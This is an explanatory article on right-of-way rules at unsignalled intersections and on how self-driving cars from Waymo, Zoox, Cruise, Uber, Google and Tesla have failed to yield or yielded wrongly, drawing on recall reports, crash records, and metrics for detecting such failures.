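# Right-of-way violations by self-driving cars at intersections without traffic signals

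## Who has the right of way when there is no traffic light?

Right of way, also called priority, is the legal claim to go first where the paths of two road users cross or join. A working traffic light settles the order by showing red to one side. Intersections without a working light include crossings with no signs, side roads that end at a stop or yield sign, all-way stops, roundabouts, and junctions whose lights have lost power. Drivers there work out the order from the layout, the signs, who arrived first, and what the others seem about to do. A self-driving car has to work out the same order from sensor readings, and it can make a mistake by failing to yield or by waiting when it has priority.

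Lawmakers usually define right of way as the other party's duty to yield. Under the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *CACI No. 701. Definition of Right-of-Way* (2023), a person who must yield has to let the other go first. In Britain, according to The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the rules "do not give you the right of way in any circumstance" and only advise drivers when to give way.

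### Crossings with no signs

At an intersection with no signs or signals, California's *Vehicle Code section 21800* requires an approaching driver to yield to any vehicle that has already entered from the other road. If two cars enter at the same time, the driver on the left yields to the driver on the right, so a car coming from the south would yield to one coming from the east.

Giving priority to the car that enters the crossing first does not always prevent a collision. Suppose both cars travel at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with the southern car 20 metres from the crossing and the eastern car 25. The southern car enters after 2 seconds and the eastern car after 2.5, so on a literal reading of the rule the southern car has priority. But it must travel about 12 metres, the 7-metre width of the road plus its own length, to clear the crossing. It does not do so until 3.2 seconds, so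 the two cars collide. The eastern driver can do little to prevent this, because the duty to yield begins only when the southern car enters. By then the eastern car is 5 metres from the crossing, and even hard braking from that speed takes six or seven metres.

Illinois faced the same problem. Its statute had much the same two clauses from 1953, and the commentary in the Illinois Courts' *Motor Vehicles* notes that two cars that have really entered together can usually no longer avoid each other. Illinois judges therefore consider times and distances. The car on the left goes first only if, with both cars driven at a reasonable speed, it would clear the other's path before the other entered. In the example, the southern car has to yield. If the eastern car were 40 metres away instead, the southern car could go first, because the eastern car would arrive at 4 seconds, when the crossing was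 empty. A 1969 rewrite of the statute did not remove the difficulty, and the judges' instruction omits the statute's wording because it is ambiguous and would confuse a jury. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Right-of-way at intersection; no traffic controls* (2025) contains nearly the same test. The test uses the speed at which the other driver ought to be travelling, although whether the cars collide depends on that driver's actual speed.

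Much of Europe has a simpler rule. Article 18 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), the Vienna treaty that standardises road rules among its member states, requires drivers in countries that keep to the right to give way to vehicles approaching from their right, regardless of who arrived first. Countries that keep to the left may choose their own rule. Britain has none, and The Highway Code warns of "unmarked junctions where nobody has priority".

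The difference is clearest at T-junctions. In California, a driver on a road that ends at the junction yields to traffic on the road that continues. Article 18 makes exceptions only for dirt tracks, paths and exits from private property, so on an unsigned street in Germany, a driver going straight ahead must give way to a car emerging from a side street on the right. Software that applied the Californian rule in Germany would give the right of way to the wrong car. Human drivers make this mistake too. In the U.S. Army's *Stay safe driving*, a specialist who tests American drivers in Germany named ignorance of "right before left" as the biggest weakness he saw.

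### Stop signs and the "immediate hazard"

At an all-way stop, every driver must stop first. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* then gives the turn to whoever arrived first, with ties again going to the driver on the right. This settles a tie between two cars unless they face each other. When four cars arrive together from different directions, each has another on its right, so drivers who follow the rule strictly will wait forever. This is a deadlock, in which each road user waits for another to go. People break it by waving or edging forward, and California law allows for this. Under instruction 702 in Forms Workflow's *California Jury Instructions*, a driver who reasonably believes that another has given up the right of way may go first. British drivers, however, are advised never to assume that flashing headlights are an invitation to proceed.

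Where only the side road has a stop sign, a driver on that road must stop and then, under section 21802 of the California Legislature's *Vehicle Code*, yield to vehicles that have approached on the other road or are close enough to be an "immediate hazard". The driver must keep yielding until it is possible to go with "reasonable safety". A driver at a yield sign has the same duty but does not have to stop first. So a van pulling out of a side street may go if the nearest car on the main road is 200 metres away, but not if it is 20 metres away. Between those distances, the answer depends on how "immediate hazard" and "reasonable safety" are interpreted, since neither phrase specifies a number.

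The official explanation of "immediate hazard" helps a little. Under Instruction 703, which Forms Workflow also reproduces, a vehicle is an immediate hazard if it is so near, or coming so fast, that a reasonably careful person would realise there was a danger of collision. British Columbia's statute uses the same phrase, but judges there apply a more exact test. According to DriveSmartBC's *CASE LAW*, they ask whether the oncoming driver would have to take "sudden or violent action". If that driver could stop safely on seeing the other car start to cross, the crossing is lawful and the oncoming driver must slow down.

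These tests can give different answers. Suppose a driver needs 5 seconds to turn across a road, and an oncoming car is 60 metres away at 50 km/h. The car will arrive in 4.3 seconds, so the paths conflict unless it slows. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, it can stop in about 40 metres. The turn is lawful in British Columbia, while a California jury could plausibly find it lawful or unlawful. The Convention's definition of "give way" is closer to the Canadian test because it forbids only a manoeuvre that might compel others to change speed or direction *abruptly*. A driver can therefore give way and still cause someone to slow slightly.

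### Turns, roundabouts and merges

Turns across oncoming traffic (left turns in most of the world, right turns in Britain) have their own rule. In California, the turning driver must yield to every oncoming vehicle close enough to be a hazard "at any time during the turning movement". The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 704. Left Turns (Veh. Code, § 21801)* (2025) requires the driver to check for such vehicles before crossing each lane. If a bus stops to let the turning car through, the driver must still check for a car coming up beside the bus.

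Once the turning driver has yielded and signalled, oncoming drivers must yield to them. Sections 21802 to 21804 reverse priority in the same way at stop signs, yield signs and driveway exits. Priority can therefore change during a manoeuvre, and a driver who hesitates after gaining it can share the blame for a collision. In *Stempowicz v Dobbs*, a Canadian case that DriveSmartBC reports, a woman began a left turn when the oncoming driver was far enough away to stop, which gave her the right of way. She then foresaw a collision and stopped unexpectedly in the junction, and the two cars hit. The judge put 90% of the fault on the oncoming driver, who was speeding and had assumed that he could carry on, and 10% on her.

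At a roundabout, Californian drivers yield to all traffic already circulating. Under The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, British drivers give priority to traffic from their right, which has the same effect because circulating traffic in Britain comes from the right. In countries that drive on the right, circulating traffic comes from the left. If a roundabout there had no signs, Article 18 read literally would require circulating cars to give way to entering ones, which is why the yield signs at the entries matter so much.

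The rules on merging are the loosest. A driver joining a freeway from a ramp yields, in the DMV's words, to "the traffic already occupying the lanes", and a driver who moves left or right must use reasonable care. In Britain a driver changing lanes should not force anyone else to change course or speed. As worded, this is stricter than the Convention, which only prohibits forcing others to do so "abruptly". In slow queues, such as at roadworks, British guidance advises merging in turn, which gives a car at the end of a closing lane something like a claim to the next gap, but not a legally enforceable right.

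### Pedestrians and dark signals

The California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 21950* requires drivers to yield to pedestrians in marked crosswalks and in the unmarked crosswalks that exist by law at intersections without painted lines. It also bars pedestrians from suddenly stepping off the kerb into the path of a car too close to stop, and from needlessly holding up traffic while in a crosswalk. It does not mention pedestrians who are still standing at the kerb.

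In Britain, drivers at a zebra crossing, a striped crossing without lights, "should" give way to people waiting and "MUST" give way to anyone who has moved onto it. *The Highway Code* (2024) explains that breaking a "MUST" rule is an offence, whereas ignoring a "should" rule is not in itself grounds for prosecution, though a court may use it as evidence of liability. The Convention's wording goes furthest, requiring drivers to approach crossings without signals slowly enough not to endanger pedestrians "using, or about to use" them. Drivers therefore have to predict what pedestrians will do, and a woman looking at her phone a step from the kerb may be about to cross or waiting for a taxi.

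When its lights fail, a signalised junction becomes an unsignalised one. Drivers in California must then stop and go when it is safe. If two vehicles arrive at the same time, the rules for a crossing without signs apply, including the exception for roads that end there. British drivers treat the junction as unmarked and proceed with great care, so no one has priority or has to stop. A power cut can disable the lights at dozens of junctions at once.

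### Priority is not a licence

In all of these cases, road users must take care even when the rules give them priority. The Judicial Council of California's instruction 701 requires a person with the right of way to use reasonable care to avoid an accident. It cites judgments that the favoured driver "may not proceed blindly in disregard of an obvious danger" and that a pedestrian's right in a crosswalk is "preferential, but not absolute". The New Mexico Supreme Court's commentary describes right of way as a relative right. Article 18 requires drivers to approach slowly enough to stop for anyone who has priority.

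This caution has a limit, though. In one of the judgments under instruction 701, a driver who has entered the junction before the other car approaches may assume that the other will obey the law and slow down. The Convention also forbids impeding others by driving "abnormally slowly without proper cause". A driver who stops for every car that might run a stop sign therefore fails to meet the standard too. Drivers are expected to rely on others to obey the law while watching for signs that they won't, and how much to do of each is a matter of judgement.

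### How a car arrives at a decision

A conventional self-driving system splits this judgement among several parts. Engineers prepare a map in advance that records the lanes, stop lines and signs, and often which lane must yield to which. Perception software uses readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to list nearby road users with their positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each may go over the next several seconds, usually as a handful of possible paths with probabilities. The planner then chooses the car's path and speed.

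Suppose a self-driving car is waiting at a stop sign to turn onto a main road. Its map shows that it must yield. Its perception system detects a van 70 metres away, and its prediction system estimates, say, an 80% chance that the van will go straight on and a 20% chance that it will turn off. The planner works out when each vehicle would occupy the conflict zone, the area of road where their paths overlap, and compares the available time with a threshold. This comparison, called gap acceptance, turns "immediate hazard" into a number. An earlier error, such as a sign missing from the map, a cyclist hidden behind a hedge or a wrong prediction about the van, makes the comparison unreliable. At an all-way stop, the system must also remember the order in which vehicles arrived, because it can't see that order once everyone has stopped.

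Newer systems learn all or most of these steps together. Developers train one large neural network, mainly on recordings of human driving, to turn camera images into a path, sometimes with separate safety checks after it. Such a network may contain no written rule about yielding to the right, and instead learn from examples of people who mostly did so and of people who rolled through stop signs.

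The label "self-driving" also covers two different products. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, such as certain streets or weather, with no human supervising. Waymo's driverless taxis use this kind of system. Driver assistance may steer, brake and even turn at junctions, but a human must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. The system that Tesla sells to car owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance. The difference matters for right of way. If an assisted car starts to pull out in front of a truck and the human brakes, no violation occurs, although the software made the error. A driverless taxi has no human driver to correct the same error.

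### Three outcomes to keep apart

Return to the car at the stop sign. In one version it pulls out and the van has to brake hard. The car has failed to yield: it entered the conflict zone when the van had the claim to go first, and it impeded or endangered the van. (How hard the van must brake before this counts is a question that any computer check has to answer with a number.)

If the self-driving car is on the main road and a van pulls out quickly from a side street in front of it, the van has failed to yield. A photograph of the crash may look the same as one where the car failed to yield, but here the van is the first to be legally at fault. The car may also be partly at fault, since it must still be driven with reasonable care and might have detected that the van was coming too fast to stop.

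A self-driving car can also fail to go when it should. It may wait at the line when the main road is clear for 200 metres, or let three other vehicles go ahead of it at an all-way stop where it has priority. Neither violates anyone's right of way, so a count of failures to yield would not include either. But both hold up the driver behind, who may pull out to get around the car.

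## Why do self-driving cars fail to yield, or yield when they should not?

A self-driving car that pulls out in front of a van may have had the wrong rule for the junction, an incomplete view of the road, a bad forecast of what the van would do, or settings that allowed too small a gap. These mistakes look the same to a bystander, and telling them apart takes information from inside the company. In the United States, the fullest public source is usually the recall report, in which a manufacturer formally notifies the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, that a product has a safety defect. The repair for driving software is normally an update that doesn't require a workshop visit. Manufacturers write these reports themselves and tend to describe their own mistakes in mild terms.

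Some of the best-documented cases happened at junctions with working traffic lights, but they are relevant here because the light did not determine who should go first. For example, a driver turning left on an ordinary green light must yield to oncoming traffic, just as at a junction with no light.

### The wrong rule

When the map is wrong, a conventional system applies the wrong right-of-way rule. If the map marks a junction as an all-way stop when only the side road has stop signs, a car on the side road will stop, wait its turn, and then pull out in front of traffic that has no stop sign. If the map instead marks an all-way stop as a stop for the side road only, the car will wait for a gap in traffic even when it is its turn to go. Cameras that read signs can catch either mistake, unless a branch or a parked truck covers the sign.

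The clearest documented case of software applying the wrong priority involves school buses. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving off too early after stopping for these buses. Waymo's explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is that the software also had a rule to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it to clear the path. The recalls by Cruise, Zoox and Waymo that followed crashes at or near junctions had other causes.

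The rule telling Waymo's cars to clear the way had been in the software before without making them move when they should have stayed stopped for a school bus. The trouble began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do and exposed a bad ranking of rules in another part of the system. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over clearing the way.

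The update may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because Waymo's cars had kept passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the update. Either the update was incomplete or more than one problem caused the cars to pass buses.

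### Traffic the car cannot see

A car with the right rule still has to see the traffic it must yield to. How far it needs to see depends on the speed of that traffic and on how long the car will be in its way. Germbek, Kurzhanskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Operation of Automated Vehicles in Intersections*, give a formula for a turn across oncoming traffic. The clear view must reach at least

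L = v × (t + b)

where v is the speed of the oncoming traffic, t is the time the turn takes and b is a safety margin. If the turn takes 5 seconds, the margin is 1 second and the traffic moves at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), the car needs to see 83 metres.

If the car can see that far, nobody has to brake. Under the British Columbian test, the car needs to see only as far as the oncoming driver's stopping distance, which is shorter. The last column gives that distance, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 5 metres per second squared.

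| Speed of priority traffic | View needed so that nobody has to brake | View needed if the other driver can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 50 m | 19 m |
| 50 km/h | 83 m | 40 m |
| 64 km/h (40 mph) | 107 m | 59 m |
| 100 km/h | 167 m | 119 m |

Germbek and colleagues assumed sensors with a range of 100 to 200 metres, so on a fast rural road the sensors' range could limit how far the car can see. In a town, the limit is usually something at the roadside. For example, a car may be pulling out of a side street with vans parked along the main road to its left. The nearest van is 5 metres to the left of the car, and traffic approaches from that side in a lane whose middle is 2 metres out from the vans. The car's main sensors are on the roof, about 2 metres behind the front bumper. When the sensors are 3 metres short of the vans' outer sides, they can see only 8 metres along the middle of the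 lane (by similar triangles, 5 × 5/3). To see 83 metres, they must come within 13 centimetres of being level with the vans' outer sides, and by then the bumper is almost in the middle of the lane. Even a 40-metre view requires them to come within 29 centimetres.

When a van blocks its view, a self-driving car has to enter the conflict zone to find out whether it must yield. Human drivers have the same problem, so they lean forward and creep out, which also gives approaching drivers time to notice them. A self-driving car can creep out too, and sensors on its front corners help it see past the van while the rest of the car is still out of the lane.

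If the car goes without checking the hidden stretch of road, the danger depends on whether a vehicle is there. If traffic arrives at random, as Germbek and colleagues assume for roads without queues, the chance that at least one vehicle is in the hidden stretch is 1 − e^(−qT), where q is the number of vehicles per second and T is the time in seconds a vehicle takes to cross the stretch. Here 75 metres are hidden, which takes 5.4 seconds to drive. The chance is 36% with 300 vehicles an hour and about 4% with 30. A driver who ignores blind corners on quiet streets will therefore usually meet no other vehicle, and software that learns from its own driving may never learn to stop at them.

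Traffic lights remove much of the danger from road users that a self-driving car can't see. Germbek and colleagues count seven conflict zones for a right turn at an ordinary crossroads: two with cars, three with bicycles and two with pedestrians. In their example, a vehicle waiting in the next lane hides three of the seven. This does no harm if the turning car has a green light, because the road users it can't see are facing a red light or a "don't walk" sign. Without lights, road users in all three hidden zones may move.

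The best-studied crash of this kind happened at an intersection with a traffic signal in Tempe, Arizona, on 24 March 2017. A Volvo that Uber was testing in automated mode collided with a Honda that was turning left across three oncoming lanes, two of them full of stopped cars. The Volvo came down the empty third lane at 38 mph, just under the 40 mph limit, and entered the intersection on a yellow light. The crash flipped the Volvo onto its side, but nobody was seriously injured.

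The stopped cars blocked the view from both the Honda and the Volvo. Germbek and colleagues calculate that the Honda's driver could see about 10 feet into the third lane, a distance the Volvo covered in less than a fifth of a second. She saw nothing there and drove ahead. The Volvo had no view of the Honda until the Volvo was within 10 feet of the stop line. At the speed it was going, the Volvo needed 49 feet to stop, even braking about as hard as tyres allow. It could have stopped within 10 feet only at about 17 mph or less.

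The Volvo had the right of way and the Honda's driver should have yielded, so a count of the software's own violations would leave this crash out. But the Volvo's software had made no allowance for someone turning through the queue. Germbek and colleagues list three possible errors: the software may not have registered that oncoming drivers could turn left at that moment, it did not predict the yellow light, and it did not account for what the queue was hiding. They add that a human driver would probably have slowed down.

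One explanation is that all these failures result from missing information, which forces drivers and software alike to choose between slowing for a vehicle that may not exist and continuing in the hope that the way is clear. The proposed remedy is to install sensors at the junction that warn approaching cars when a blind zone is occupied, at $25,000 to $100,000 for each signalised intersection. A quiet crossroads without traffic signals is unlikely to get that money, so cars there must rely on their own sensors.

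### Misreading what others will do

On 14 February 2016, one of Google's automated Lexuses was preparing to turn right at a signalised junction in Mountain View, California, according to the crash report that Google filed with the California DMV. It moved to the right-hand side of a wide lane to pass the cars waiting to go straight on, but sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path and it stopped. After the light turned green and a few cars had passed it, the Lexus started to move back towards the middle of the lane at less than 2 mph and struck the side of a bus travelling at about 15 mph.

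The bus had the better claim to the right of way because the Lexus was entering moving traffic. Both the software and the test driver, who had seen the bus in his mirror, predicted that the bus would slow down or stop. Their agreement suggests that the prediction wasn't absurd. The error was acting on it with so little room to spare, when waiting for the bus to pass would have taken a few seconds. Google accepted some of the responsibility and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to give way.

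Self-driving cars can also wrongly predict that another car will not yield. On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, collided with a car that had been edging out of a driveway in Las Vegas. The software predicted that the car would keep coming, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the car had stopped to yield (Carrier Management, 2025). If the car was coming from the right, the steering makes sense, because the software would have expected the car to move out of that space.

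Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), it attributes the problem to an "inaccurately confident" prediction at speeds over 40 mph, especially about vehicles that creep forward out of driveways and eventually stop. A driver waiting to pull out often rolls forward a little to get a better view, and from the main road this looks much like the start of a violation. If the software had given the car a 60% chance of continuing, braking in lane would have been the better choice, because it helps whether or not the car stops, while steering around the car helps only if the prediction is right.

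A more complicated failure occurred on 3 June 2022, when a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was turning left. Another vehicle was approaching from the opposite direction at about 40 mph, in a lane for buses and right turns with a 25 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise's software predicted that this vehicle would turn right and enter the side road at the same time as the Cruise car, so the software's emergency component, the "reflexive planner", braked hard. The other driver then left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

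The recall report does not mention whether the junction had a signal, but Cruise's crash report to the California DMV describes a left turn on a green light at Geary Boulevard and Spruce Street in San Francisco. But the green light did not determine which vehicle should go first.

Police found the other driver mostly at fault, for speeding in a turning lane. Cruise argued that its software had faced two risks and chosen the one less likely to lead to a serious collision. It also pointed out that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type. Even so, Cruise stopped making these turns for a time and recalled the software on 80 vehicles. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) says that NHTSA suggested the recall and that the company agreed in "deference to the agency's position".

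The filing weakens Cruise's defence because the company determined that its updated software, released a month later, would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash, which means there was a third option that the older software did not find.

### Stopping in the wrong place

The Cruise car made a wrong prediction, and its response left it stopped in the path of oncoming traffic. A car can fail to yield by staying in the conflict zone as well as by entering it, and a planner that keeps revising its decision is prone to staying there.

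Aborting a left turn partway can keep a car in the oncoming lane longer than completing it. Suppose a car starts the turn from rest, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. The oncoming lane begins 4 metres ahead and is 3.5 metres wide, and the car is 4.5 metres long, so it must travel 12 metres to get clear, which takes about 3.5 seconds. After 2 seconds its nose has just reached the lane. If the planner then aborts the turn and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the car stops a second later with its nose 2 metres into the lane, blocking more than half of it. Continuing would have cleared the lane in another 1.5 seconds, while stopping and setting off again takes about 3.5.

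In this example, the car can cancel the turn cleanly only within about 1.6 seconds of starting it. If it brakes later, it stops inside the conflict zone, and continuing is often safer. A planner that reselects the lowest-risk action several times a second can brake anyway, because braking always looks like the careful choice. The Canadian driver in *Stempowicz v Dobbs* made the same mistake when she stopped halfway through her turn.

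Zoox had a related problem later in 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), the company reported that its vehicles had crossed the lane line unnecessarily at or near intersections and that some might then stop in front of the oncoming lane. An approaching driver may not notice or react to a vehicle stopped there. A car with this fault can get in an oncoming driver's way without misjudging a gap in traffic. All Zoox vehicles in public use had updated software by 19 December.

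### Breaking the rule on purpose

Tesla deliberately built a rolling-stop feature into Full Self-Driving Beta, an earlier version of its supervised driver assistance. In January 2022 it recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because the feature could take them through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping.

Tesla's recall filing lists the conditions under which the feature let a car enter a junction without stopping completely. The driver had to have the feature switched on. The car had to be approaching the junction below 5.6 mph, with good visibility and a speed limit of 30 mph or less on every road into it. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Otherwise, the car was meant to stop completely. Tesla reported no crashes or injuries from the feature, and disabled it with an update.

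Tesla's rolling-stop feature dropped the duty to stop but kept the duty to yield, so if the junction really was empty, nobody lost their turn. There is a reasonable case for the feature, since people roll through empty junctions all the time, and a car doing 5.6 mph can stop within a metre once the brakes are on. But the feature relied on the car having detected everyone at the junction. A full stop gives the sensors and the human supervisor a couple of extra seconds to find a cyclist they missed, and the feature removed that time when the car had detected nobody. The rolling stop was also illegal, and Tesla had designed the car to do it.

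### When the rule changes

Maps and signs show who normally has right of way at a junction. During a power cut, or when a police officer is directing traffic, different rules apply, and a self-driving car has to notice the change.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure at the utility PG&E blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights failed along major roads, and the resulting jams forced police to direct traffic at some intersections. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped during the outage.

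Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's explanation. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, much as Californian law does, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. At some of them, however, the software requested a "confirmation check" before the car moved. Company staff known as remote assistance answer these requests from afar, without steering the car. With so many lights out at once, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited on streets that were already jammed.

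When cars request help faster than staff can answer, the queue grows quickly. If staff can answer 60 requests an hour and 90 arrive each hour, 60 cars are waiting after two hours, and the newest has an hour to wait. In practice the queue would grow faster, because a stopped car blocks other cars, some of which then request help too. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, notes images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, a company has to release the cars in the right order, which is difficult if it treats each car as a separate problem.

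Before Waymo gave its account, Smith suggested several possible causes. The blackout might have cut the wireless link between the cars and the staff. The staff might have given instructions that the cars' software then rejected. Or the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account, which Smith added later, describes a backlog and slow responses, which supports a version of the last explanation. Waymo did not publish how many cars got stuck, where they stopped or for how long, so the 7,000 successful crossings do not show how often the cars failed. If one crossing in a hundred had ended in a long wait, about 70 cars would have blocked the road.

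Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It also began an update that alerts the cars to regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and was adjusting them for a larger fleet. Reducing the checks leaves fewer cars stranded, but when a car proceeds without one, no person reviews its decision before it acts.

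Smith also questioned how the industry classifies these cars. On its usual scale of automation, a level 4 system must be able to reach a safe state without human help. He argued that a system arguably belongs at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, if its cars pause in a live lane while they wait for an answer, which a human driver would not do.

Police officers at a junction create a different difficulty, because an officer's raised hand overrides signs, lights and arrival order, and still applies after the officer turns away. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a company statement that dates two Waymo recalls to 19 November 2026, one about freeway lanes closed for construction and the other about junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet, according to *Waymo Issues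 Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

The Chinese news outlet 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) summarises NHTSA's notice of the hand-signal recall. A car would stop for an officer's gestures but might then enter the junction without permission. The defect affected software older than an update of 17 September 2026. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer, who was then temporarily blocked from view. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

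A crash in Austin, Texas, in May 2026 fits that description fairly well. According to the narrative Waymo submitted to NHTSA, published in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a Waymo car stopped at an intersection where officers were directing traffic. It moved off once the cross traffic had cleared, just as another car came through at an officer's direction. The Waymo car slowed to yield, but they collided, and both needed towing. Nobody reported an injury. The narrative does not mention a blocked view, and Waymo has not publicly said that this crash prompted the recall, so the link is only a possibility.

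The Waymo car in Austin did what would have been sensible at an ordinary stop sign, where a car should go once the cross traffic has cleared. It was wrong to go because the officer's instructions had replaced the stop sign's rule and did not yet allow it. The software has to remember an instruction after it loses sight of the person who gave it, much as it has to remember the order of arrival at an all-way stop, and it has to decide when the instruction has expired. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* raises further cases, such as a person who waves a car through a red light but isn't a police officer. People could easily abuse software that always obeyed gestures, but ignoring gestures altogether would make cars drive into junctions against police orders.

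### Errors of fact and errors of judgement

These failures can be sorted into errors of fact, where the car's action would have been right if everything the software had recorded about the scene had been true, and errors of judgement, where the action would still have been wrong. Usually a person made the error of judgement months earlier, when choosing a rule or a threshold.

A wrong sign on the map is a factual error. The Las Vegas crash is close to one, since Zoox's software steered sensibly around a car that it wrongly predicted would keep coming. But predictions aren't quite facts, and a forecast that gives a bus a 70% chance of slowing may be good even if the bus doesn't slow. In Mountain View, the software made a judgement when it moved despite the risk of hitting a bus.

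The Tempe crash was an error of judgement. Uber's software correctly detected nothing in the Volvo's path, but it was wrong to treat a space it couldn't see as empty at 38 mph. Tesla's rolling stops were also a judgement, as was the Cruise car's decision to stop where it did, although a false prediction prompted that decision. Waymo's school-bus failure involved both a factual error and an error of judgement. The software wrongly calculated that the car was in the way, but the car should have stayed stopped even if it had been. Waymo addressed the second error by changing how the software ranks staying stopped against getting out of the way.

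The hand-signal recall is harder to classify because the public descriptions fit two explanations. The software may have lost its record of the officer's order, which would be an error of fact. Or it may have kept the record and moved because the road looked clear, which would mean someone had set a bad rule for how long an order lasts when the officer is out of sight.

Better sensors, maps and training data reduce errors of fact much more than errors of judgement, where someone must weigh risk against delay. According to Waymo, its cars read the dark signals correctly during the San Francisco blackout and applied a suitable rule, but got stuck because the company had programmed them to request permission too often.

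## How can "failed to yield" be defined so that a computer can check it?

To count failures to yield, or to compare two versions of a car's software, an engineer needs a test that a program can run on a recorded drive. Legally, a car fails to yield if it impedes or endangers someone who had the right to go first. But a recording is a list of positions and speeds, perhaps ten a second, and doesn't label whether anyone was impeded.

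### Why a collision count will not do

Counting crashes is an unreliable way to detect failures to yield. It would wrongly include Uber's Volvo, which had the right of way when it crashed in Tempe, and miss a car that pulls out and makes a van brake hard without touching anything. In 63 staged encounters in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), simulated cars never collided, yet the car on the main road gave way to the car from the side road in 59% of them.

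Crashes are also too rare to be a reliable measure. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to score dangerous traffic situations, points out that a safety argument based only on accidents uses a tiny sample, so chance can swing the result. Counting near misses enlarges the sample. Simulation can supply any number of miles, but Bozga and Sifakis (2021), in *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that even billions of simulated miles without an accident prove little unless someone can explain how they relate to real ones.

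### Priority, order and hindrance

A better test first finds two road users whose paths share a conflict zone and works out which had priority, using the map, the signs and sometimes the order of arrival. It then checks which of them used the zone first. If the one with priority went first, the other yielded.

A car without priority can go first and still have done nothing wrong, as when it pulls out of a side street into a decent gap in traffic on the main road. Whether it failed to yield depends on whether it left the driver with priority worse off. To check this, an engineer has to compare what happened with how that driver would have carried on if the other car had waited. In a simulator, the engineer can rerun the drive without the other car. With a recording from a real street, the engineer has to make an assumption, usually that the priority car would have kept its speed.

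The program has to repeat this for every priority vehicle in range. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a system for training driving models, includes a left-turn example that warns against assuming the whole stream is clear once the first oncoming car has passed. A monitor that checks only the nearest car makes the same mistake.

### Three ways to measure hindrance

Suppose a car is waiting at the end of a side street with its nose 2 metres short of the conflict zone. The zone is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 4.5 metres long, so it must travel 10 metres to clear the zone. This takes 4.0 seconds if it accelerates gently from rest at 1.25 metres per second squared (m/s²). Meanwhile, a car with priority approaches at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h.

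If the priority car starts 70 metres away, it arrives after 5.0 seconds without braking, and pulling out in front of it is acceptable. If it starts 42 metres away, it would arrive after 3.0 seconds, while the other car is still in the zone, so the priority car's driver has to brake. Under the definition used here, the other car has then failed to yield.

The simplest measurement is post-encroachment time:

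PET = time the second road user enters the zone − time the first road user leaves it

In the 70-metre case, PET is 5.0 − 4.0 = 1.0 second. In the 42-metre case, PET depends on how hard the priority driver brakes, and it is also 1.0 second if the driver brakes just enough to arrive at 5.0 seconds. The two recordings then have the same PET, although only one contains a violation. PET measures how close the cars came to sharing the zone, not what the priority driver had to do to keep them apart.

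PET can make bad driving look safer than good driving. If a car stops in the middle of the zone for ten seconds and then drives off, and the priority car takes 2 seconds to get moving and enter, PET is 2.0 seconds, which looks safer than the blameless 70-metre case.

The second measurement is time to collision, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to a 1972 paper by Hayward. For one car following another, it is:

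TTC = distance between them ÷ (speed of the car behind − speed of the car in front)

When one car follows another, they can collide only if the car behind is faster. At a crossing, the program extends both vehicles' paths forward at their current speeds and calculates when, if ever, they would collide.

TTC is useless at the moment the car decides to pull out, because it assumes the car will keep its current speed of zero and so predicts no collision. A few tenths of a second later, it begins to predict a crash even in the harmless 70-metre case, because it doesn't account for the car's acceleration. This warning lasts until 2.0 seconds after the start, when TTC reaches its lowest value of 3.0 seconds. In the 42-metre case, with the priority driver braking to leave a gap of 1.0 second, the lowest value is about 1.5 seconds. TTC therefore separates the two cases if the threshold is set between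 1.5 and 3.0 seconds.

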